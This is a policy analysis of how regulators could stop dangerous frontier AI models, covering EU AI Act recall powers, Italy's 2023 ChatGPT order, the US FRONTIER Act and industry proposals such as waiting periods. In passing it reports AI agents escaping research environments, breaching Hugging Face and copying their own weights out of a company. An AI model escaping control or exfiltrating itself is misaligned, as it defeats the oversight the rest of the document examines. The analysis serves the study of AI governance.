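Under Article 93, the Commission can ask for safeguards only after an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, but the clause on withdrawal and recall has no such condition. Read literally, the article lets the Commission ask a company to take a model off the market, a harsher measure, on weaker grounds. EU courts require regulators' measures to be proportionate, so a recall without an evaluation would be risky to defend. The Commission will probably want an evaluation first unless the danger is urgent.

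Article 93 also describes all these measures as things the Commission "may request". ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains that a company that intentionally or negligently ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission cannot shut down a model itself, so a company that refused could keep selling it while the Commission prepared its findings and waited at least 21 days for a reply.

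The maximum fine depends on the previous year's turnover, so it lags behind the revenue of companies growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If that quarter was typical of the year, the ceiling for a fine imposed in 2026 would be about $170 million, less than one day of its revenue in late 2026. From January 2027 the ceiling would exceed $1 billion, because Anthropic's revenue in the first three quarters of 2026 was more than $33 billion. The 2027 ceiling would be about a thousand times the maximum penalty for a violation of California's SB 53.

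The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office a second route, through products. It now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, and can inspect the company's EU premises and restrict or recall the product. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which for Anthropic would be about $9 million a day at its late 2026 revenue. But this route enforces the rules for AI systems, which for now mostly ban certain uses and require labels on AI-generated content, so it is not well suited to a model that is dangerous because it can hack.

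### The company's rights

The Act gives model providers the procedural rights in an older EU law on product safety, according to the text reproduced by Springlex. Under that law, an authority must state its exact grounds and hear the company before acting. If the matter is too urgent for that, it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. It must also lift the measure promptly once the company shows that it has fixed the problem. Anthropic had none of these protections when the US Commerce Department acted in June 2026.

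A company facing a fine can also see the documents behind the Commission's findings and reply with up to 50 pages of argument. It can challenge a Commission decision in the EU courts, but the decision stays in force in the meantime unless a judge suspends it.

A company may also avoid an order by offering to reduce the risk. The AI Office can hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the company before the Commission requests any measure. If the company makes such an offer during the dialogue, the Commission can make it legally binding and close the matter. Anthropic's June commitments to the Commerce Department were a looser version of this arrangement.

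### How long a stop would take

Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company whose model can take over a water plant, has already launched the model in Europe when the scientific panel learns of the test results and alerts the AI Office. The AI Office takes its full two weeks to respond, gives Larkfield three weeks to answer questions, and spends six weeks testing the model. Larkfield then gets two weeks to respond to a proposed withdrawal. The process takes 13 weeks, although the three-week and six-week figures are guesses and the AI Office could act without an alert. Customers could use the model throughout, and Larkfield's engineers might have finished its successor by the end.

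The Commission's July 2026 procedural rules give it a faster option. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding (one based on a first look at the evidence) that the company has broken the Act, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This could take only days.

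The urgent route has two weaknesses. First, the Commission must be able to point to a breach, so a company that had followed the rules and still produced a dangerous model could contest the order. Second, the Commission created this power in an implementing regulation, a type of secondary law, based on articles of the Act that concern evaluations and the procedure for fines. A company might argue that these articles do not authorise the Commission to block a model, and no court has considered the question.

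### Older models, training and internal use

The Commission's powers do not yet cover models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3. Enforcement for these models begins in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The exception makes little difference at the frontier, because developers have replaced nearly all of their leading models since August 2025.

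The more serious limit is that the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the EU market. The model rules apply to companies that place a model on that market, wherever they are based. A company that plans to sell a model in Europe still has some duties while training it. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The duty to assess systemic risks also covers those that come from a model's development.

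Whether the Act covers internal use is less clear. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, exempts a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product to others and do not affect people's rights. A company that uses an unreleased model to write the code for its next product might find it hard to argue that this use is not essential. Recitals guide judges but do not bind them, and nobody has tested this one in court.

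Even if the duties apply early, the strongest remedies do not, because restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model means limiting its supply on the EU market. The Commission could try to influence a training run by asking for measures to reduce risk, such as better isolation of test environments, but nothing in Article 93 explicitly lets it stop the run. A withdrawal would also leave the model available outside the EU.

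### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further than Article 93 on this point. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025 as a way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show compliance some other way.

The code's chapter on safety and security applies to providers of models with systemic risk. Signatories write a safety framework that defines levels of risk, states which levels are unacceptable, and leaves a margin for error. They then assess each model and may proceed if its risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon will not be, the company must act before it continues. It may need to add safeguards, hold back or withdraw the model, and then assess the risks again. The commitment covers development and use as well as release.

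Anthropic withdrew a similar promise in February 2026, but it had signed the code, so in Europe it remained committed to proceeding only if it judged the risks acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Each company sets its own criteria and makes its own judgement. The main difference from a purely voluntary policy is that the AI Office receives the company's framework and a report on each model, and can ask why the company thought a risk acceptable. The report is generally due by the time the model goes on the market, so the AI Office may see the reasoning only on launch day.

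The code also gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company. The deadline under SB 53 is 15 days.

In August 2025 the Commission announced a list of signatories to the code that included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list. The Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed. Those that did not are still subject to the Act, but the Commission has less information about how they decide whether to release a model.

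### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set asked about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, so much of the AI Office's first effort was about copyright.

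On 11 September, after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, a journalist asked Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, what the Act could do about OpenAI's agents. He replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

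By October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's breaches. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). On 6 November it sent more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had been filing incident reports but the Commission lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

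In November, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The answers would help the Commission decide whether a risk continues, which matters more for a possible stop than exactly what happened in July.

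On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Nobody has announced a panel alert, an evaluation under Article 92 or a request under Article 93.

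Lawyers disagree over whether the Act covers the incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The companies can argue that the agents escaped during research on models that were not on the market. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission would probably reply that the breaches show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is stronger for models that a company later sold in Europe or was preparing to sell there. Ordering a withdrawal would have no effect on a research model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

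Politics could also slow the Commission down. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and recalling a leading American model would be a much larger provocation than a fine. A coalition of European civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wants the Commission to be ready to use every enforcement step, up to removing a model from the market. In their open letter, which Uuk describes, they also warn that the most demanding rules depend on what companies declare about themselves.

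### Who would do the checking

The AI Office needs its own experts to test those declarations. In 2025, the Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, including lawyers, economists and administrators, and their work also covers research and support for European AI companies. In November 2026, Anthropic alone reassigned or planned to reassign more people than that to safety and security. The July amendments require the Commission to give the office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget process.

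It has some outside help. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, became its lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The scientific panel can also supply evaluators. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and the EU's cybersecurity agency was already testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September. These arrangements could shorten an evaluation considerably, but a staff of this size would struggle to examine several frontier models at once.

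### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used EU data protection law to stop ChatGPT in Italy three years before the Commission could have acted. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details.

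The Garante complained that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, and did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. It also complained that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people. The authority gave OpenAI 20 days to describe its remedies and warned of a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

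The order did not explicitly require OpenAI to switch ChatGPT off, but the service could not run in Italy without processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked Italian users on 31 March and refunded subscribers. People elsewhere kept their access because OpenAI, unlike Anthropic in June 2026, could identify the users it had to block, in this case by their Italian connections.

On 11 April the Garante published the conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by 30 April. OpenAI met enough of them to return on 28 April, after 28 days. It had made several changes:

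- It published a notice explaining what personal data it used for training.
- It gave Europeans, including people who had never used ChatGPT, a form for objecting to the use of their data.
- It let people ask for inaccurate information about them to be deleted, since it said it could not reliably correct it.
- It asked Italian users to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent.

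The Garante also required OpenAI to run a public information campaign and introduce a proper age verification system, but allowed it to do both after the service returned. The Garante kept investigating and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

The order worked quickly because the Garante could act first and hear OpenAI afterwards, and because it published specific conditions for resuming. The order was much less effective at keeping people away from the technology. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, stayed available in Italy. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the coding site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools to bypass the block rose.

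The order also did not slow the development of OpenAI's models. The changes concerned privacy and did not make the model less capable of causing harm. Data protection law let the Garante stop a service quickly, but on grounds that had little to do with how dangerous the model was.

The Garante used the same power in January 2025 against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had told the regulator it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The DeepSeek app had already disappeared from Italian app stores by then. But DeepSeek had published its model's weights, so anyone in Italy with suitable hardware could still run the model.

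## US federal bills and the call for a power to block models

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which six members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would let the US secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The European Commission can ask a company to withdraw a model from the market, but it has no clear power to stop a training run. Congress had not passed the bill by early December. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had both asked for binding rules, while President Trump had signed a voluntary accord with executives of six technology companies.

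### Who and what the FRONTIER Act covers

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same definition of a frontier model as the state laws, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations. It sorts developers into three tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
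|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; register; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed assessor to judge whether its protections are adequate |

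The state laws impose their heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The federal bill would also cover a company that spends billions on training before it has much revenue.

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the detailed rules. This official could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but only Congress could lower them. That is a serious weakness because every duty and power in the bill depends on the computing threshold of 10^26 operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models already fall below it.

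### Reports, audits and penalties

A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model would count as a critical incident even if nobody was hurt, while California's SB 53 counts it only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI would probably have had to report its July breach of Hugging Face within 72 hours of learning that its models were responsible. This assumes the main model involved was above the compute threshold, which Anthropic's Sam McCandlish doubts.

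The yearly audit, like the one in Illinois, checks only whether a company has followed its own framework. The licensed assessors of very large developers would have the harder task of judging whether the company's protections achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

If a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. Many people would object to taking that chance, especially since the company's customers get much of the benefit and strangers bear much of the risk. An assessor could give extra weight to the worst outcomes, but the definition does not require it.

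The assessor would report at least every six months to the government and the company at the same time, so management could not withhold an unwelcome finding. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it would respond to the recommendations. The text does not directly require it to follow them, although the under secretary's rules might. If the assessor decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

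Companies would choose and pay their own assessors, which gives assessors a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to counter this by requiring the under secretary to revoke an assessor's licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate protections. The exception is when the assessor had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the company failed to make.

Most violations would cost up to $1 million a day, about half a percent of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The bill would also let the US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in, ask a court for an injunction. An injunction could hold a company to any promise in its framework to withhold a model. The current state laws provide only for fines.

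### The emergency order

The secretary could order a halt in three stages:

1. **Provisional order.** The secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary explains in writing that the danger leaves no time for this.
2. **Hearing.** The company has 10 days to request one, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The secretary has to show the company the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it.
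3. **Final order.** The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the halt, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

Each order must state the criteria for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once the company meets them or the danger has passed. Unless the secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it.

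Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, which is about 80 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The criminal penalty is a stronger deterrent, because anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed others to, could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The secretary's power depends heavily on information. Larkfield, the invented company, has an unreleased model that can take over a water plant. If Larkfield is a very large developer, its licensed assessor can see the test results and must alert the secretary, who could then stop the launch, the engineers' use of the model and the successor's training run in one order. If Larkfield is only a large developer, it has no licensed assessor. A worrying test result is not a critical safety incident, so the secretary might not learn of it until the next quarterly summary, after the launch.

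The bill also sets a high standard for an order. Its threshold for catastrophic risk is the same as in the state laws, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The secretary would have struggled to show that the bypass of Fable's safeguards met this threshold, since weaker models could find the same software flaws. OpenAI's July breach was the most alarming incident of the year, but it caused little damage, so it might not have justified an order either. The bill is much better suited to a danger that has become obvious than to one that is still building up.

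### The bill's chances to move

The House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and there is no public sign of a committee vote since. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts.

The Congress elected in the midterms of 3 November 2026 takes office on 3 January 2027. Any bill that the old Congress has not passed by then expires, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce this one and take it through committee again. Because its sponsors are evenly split between the parties, it should depend less than most bills on which party leads the committees. The bill would also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto.

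The sponsors had already had to retreat from an earlier draft. The 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, published in early June, also dealt with jobs, cybersecurity and research. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. Mollenkamp, a reporter for CQ Roll Call, noted that Trahan had already drawn significant criticism for provisions like its three-year ban on state laws about AI development. The July bill's ban has no end date, but it seems to cover a narrower range of state laws.

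A Senate bill comes closer to a ban on release. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would forbid companies to release an advanced model unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to hand over their models for testing but would not have to pass the tests. Neither bill would require companies to get government approval for each model.

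### Amodei's three essays

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a government power to stop models on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department took Fable offline. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that transparency laws had been right for 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the dangers would take, but that Mythos Preview's hacking ability showed the risks had arrived. Under his proposal, based on the Federal Aviation Administration, an outside body would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

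Amodei wanted to confine this power to the four dangers and protect it against political favouritism. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that Anthropic's detailed proposal covered large developers, for instance those with more than $500 million in AI revenue, that trained models with more than 10^25 operations. The proposal's compute threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's.

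OpenAI had published its own federal proposal eight days earlier. The proposal included outside evaluators but did not let them block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The two companies then disagreed about whether the government should be able to stop a model.

In late July more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed. On 9 September OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026).

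Three days later Amodei published the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. Amodei had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He wrote that current models were "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so an extra year or two would be well worth having.

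He proposed three steps: evaluators embedded at every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. The Argentine news site Infobae, in *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), pointed out that this step lets others check what Anthropic does but does not slow the company down.

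Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman said that he agreed with Amodei on the need to pace the frontier and that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Altman also wrote that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, Constantin reported in *Sam Altman* (2026). The three executives endorsed a direction more than a binding rule. Amodei's essay proposed a speed limit on AI that improves itself, but as part of negotiations with authoritarian governments. He compared it to the SALT treaties, which limited nuclear missiles, Infobae reported. Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

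Amodei's November essay went much further than the June one. In Amodei's account, effective legislation needs five elements. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out what each would involve:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a frontier model when they began to train it and when they began to use it internally, as well as at release.
- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
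- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A much more capable model could not help to develop later frontier models for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Safety work could go ahead.
- **Pacing.** An agency would set capability thresholds, and a company could not train or release a model beyond them without matching improvements in safety. Amodei gave no figures.

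The June proposal concerned releases, so it would not have covered the research systems from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July, but the November proposal would have. The November proposal also goes beyond the FRONTIER Act, which lets the secretary act only when a catastrophe is imminent.

### Sixty days and fourteen

Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. In a passage quoted in Reece's *Today's AI safety posts* (2026), he acknowledged the difference and argued that even a short wait prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts to improve the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

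To see the effect of the two periods, suppose a developer needs 120 days to build a new model using its older ones, and its newest model makes the same work *s* times as fast. If the developer may not use its newest model for this work during the first *W* days, building the next one takes *W* + (120 − *W*) ÷ *s* days.

| Wait before the newest model may help | Newest model makes work 1.5 times as fast | Newest model makes work 5 times as fast |
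|---|---|---|
| None | 80 days | 24 days |
| 14 days | 85 days | 35 days |
| 60 days | 100 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 110 days | 96 days |

When the newest model speeds up research modestly, a 14-day wait adds only five days to the time between models. When the model makes research five times as fast, the same wait lengthens that time by almost half, and a 60-day wait triples it. A waiting period slows development little today but would slow it much more if AI research began to accelerate uncontrollably. Amodei intended this effect and compared the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

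This also explains why Anthropic did not simply adopt a 60-day wait. In the first column, a company that waited 60 days while its rivals did not wait would take 25% longer over each model. A law would impose the wait on rivals such as Google too. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) noted that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and that a Google employee had spoken of early signs of recursive self-improvement.

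The exemption for safety work could weaken both versions. Research on making a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its ability to do research. At Anthropic, the company decides whether a project counts as safety work, which Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected to. Under a law, an agency or an embedded evaluator would have to make that judgement, probably many times a week.

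### OpenAI's limit on capability

A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which had a different emphasis. They proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and said these limits could rise as safety methods improve. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), they reasoned that a system far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control, even if its developers had aligned it perfectly.

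Under their second principle, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before it passed each new capability threshold. To pass the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models. OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity is another way of expressing the pretraining loss that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan criticised.

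Amodei's waiting period limits how fast AI improves but doesn't cap its capability, so a developer that waited 90 days each time could eventually reach any level. OpenAI's limit is stricter in principle because it could stop progress at a threshold where nobody knows how to build the safeguards, but the statement leaves open who would set the thresholds and judge the safeguards. Both of OpenAI's principles resemble Amodei's fifth element, and a single law could contain both a speed limit and a capability threshold. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

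### The White House accord

Trump's answer to the September calls for a slowdown was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with six executives: Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
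2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports of both the internal team and the outside auditor.

The accord is better than many laws in two ways. It applies during training, which is when OpenAI's agents broke out, and it lets the auditor reach the directors without going through management. OpenAI's directors apparently had no such channel independent of management in July.

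But the accord sets no threshold at which a company must stop, and nobody can enforce it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it adds no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company picks its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the signatories did not agree on a common testing method. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign.

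The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The accord could help the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, because six companies have already accepted outside audits in principle, but it could also hurt them, because opponents can now say the companies are doing the work voluntarily. The accord has no equivalent of the Seoul promise not to develop a model at all if its risks were intolerable.

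### Regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would suit it. Economists call this regulatory capture: an industry's leading companies shape its regulation to keep competitors out. Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors that start-ups often cannot. The timing of Amodei's essays did not help him, since he published the second about two months before Anthropic's stock market listing and the third 11 days after it.

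The FRONTIER Act answers the simplest version of the objection that regulation protects large AI companies from competitors. Only companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years would need a licensed assessor. If compliance cost such a company $30 million a year, a hypothetical but generous figure, it would add less than 1% to its AI spending. A start-up that adapts an existing model would normally have no duties. A waiting period would also apply to the leading companies first, and competitors could catch up in the meantime, so companies seeking protection from competition would not usually ask for one.

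Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a better version of the argument in comments that Freedom Bunker republished. He objected that Amodei discussed aligning AI but not the officials who would hold a kill switch over it, and that the established companies would write the rules. The FRONTIER Act does create this second danger. It gives a new office 180 days to decide what counts as an adequate framework and who may act as an assessor, and most people who understand the subject work or have worked for the companies. The bill requires assessors to be independent of the industry and tells the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report on their independence every year, but the under secretary's own staff face no comparable check.

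### Losing ground to China

The most common objection is that American restraint would let China take the lead. Amodei shares this concern and has estimated that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

Dario Amodei would combine rules at home with stronger barriers abroad. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), the barriers would include blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote Chinese access to data centres, protecting model weights and cracking down on distillation. He named three bills that would tighten the chip controls: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Limiting Chinese developers' computing power gives American developers more time to spend on safety.

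The waiting-period example gives a rough idea of how much progress a developer would lose. In the first column, a 60-day wait cuts the pace of new models by 20%, so a developer loses about 73 days of progress a year. A Chinese rival moving at the original pace would need about two and a half years to close a six-month gap. In the second column, the wait cuts the pace by two thirds, and the rival would close the same gap in about nine months. The objection is therefore weak while AI speeds up research only modestly, and strongest in the runaway case that the waiting period is meant to prevent. However, a Chinese developer could move at the runaway pace only after building a model capable of it, and it would start months behind.

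Judging by Chinese reactions, Beijing seems unlikely to join in soon. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The plan does ask China to cooperate on safety while denying it chips, which is a difficult offer to accept. The US and Chinese governments have, however, agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

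### Abuse of the power

A government with the power to block dangerous models can also use it against a company it dislikes. Anthropic's experience in 2026 makes this more than a theoretical worry. Hashim wrote in *Government control of AI has begun* that Trump's supporters might be happy with broad executive discretion over AI now but would not be if the Democrats won in 2028.

The FRONTIER Act would be a clear improvement on the June order. Lutnick's letter gave no factual basis and no way to return to the market, and Anthropic had no independent body to appeal to. Under the bill, the secretary would have to provide the evidence, hold a hearing and tell Congress within three days of issuing an order. After a final order, the company could challenge it in a federal court in Washington.

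The first of three remaining gaps is that courts could not review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until a final order replaced it. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so a similar one could end before any judge looked at the evidence. The government has a reason for this rule, since a court that lifted an order too early might allow a catastrophe.

Another gap is that one political appointee would make the decision. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary, whom the secretary would have appointed, but could ignore the advice. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill shuts out the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests frontier models for the department. The secretary would have to apply the department's technical methods before making a final finding, but only if the department had published any.

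Finally, the bill lets federal officials restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. The June order was based on a different concern, that foreign military intelligence services might use the models. A future secretary could send a similar letter, give the same reason, and argue that none of the new protections applied. The company would then have to persuade a court that the stated reason was a pretext.

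Amodei's November proposal would create a wider power than the bill, so it needs stronger protections. Regulators who could stop a training run because its risk was "unacceptable" would have far more room for favouritism than a secretary who had to show imminent catastrophe. But if officials can act only when catastrophe is imminent, they may act too late to stop a model that has already escaped. Thresholds published in advance would limit officials' discretion and still allow early action, but nobody has yet written thresholds precise enough to do this.

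### Antitrust limits on coordination

Companies cannot easily solve the problem by agreeing among themselves. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and an agreement to delay new products looks very much like one. If Anthropic and OpenAI promised each other not to release a model for 90 days, customers could argue that they had conspired to limit supply. Good safety reasons might not be a sufficient defence.

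Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Infobae took that support to mean an antitrust exemption that would let competitors negotiate. The White House accord commits its signatories to meet regularly on safety standards, but an agreement on how to test models is legally much safer than an agreement on when to release them. Trump's signature probably would not protect an agreement on release timing.

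A statute avoids this difficulty. If Congress requires every developer to wait 60 days, each company is obeying the law and needs no agreement with the others. An exemption would be quicker to write, but it would let the leading companies decide among themselves how fast the industry moves, which would make the charge of regulatory capture much harder to answer.

### Pre-emption before the federal rules work

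The FRONTIER Act would pre-empt, or displace, some state AI laws. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, praised the bill for replacing a patchwork of state laws with uniform standards. The three laws are already so similar that avoiding a patchwork is a weak argument for pre-emption where frontier models are concerned.

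The timing is a bigger problem, because the bill sets no delay for pre-emption but gives the government and the companies months to prepare for most of the federal duties. If a new Congress passed the same text and it became law on 1 March 2027, the three states would immediately lose the power to enforce most of their requirements. The federal system for reporting incidents might not open until 28 August. Large developers would not have to publish frameworks or have audits until 1 March 2028. If the department licensed its first assessor in December 2027, very large developers would have until December 2028 to hire one.

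The secretary's emergency power and the duty to publish a report on each new model would both take effect on the first day. For about six months, though, no law might require a company to tell any government that it had lost control of a model. The secretary would have the power to stop a model without the information needed to use that power, and the states would have lost the little information they had begun to collect.

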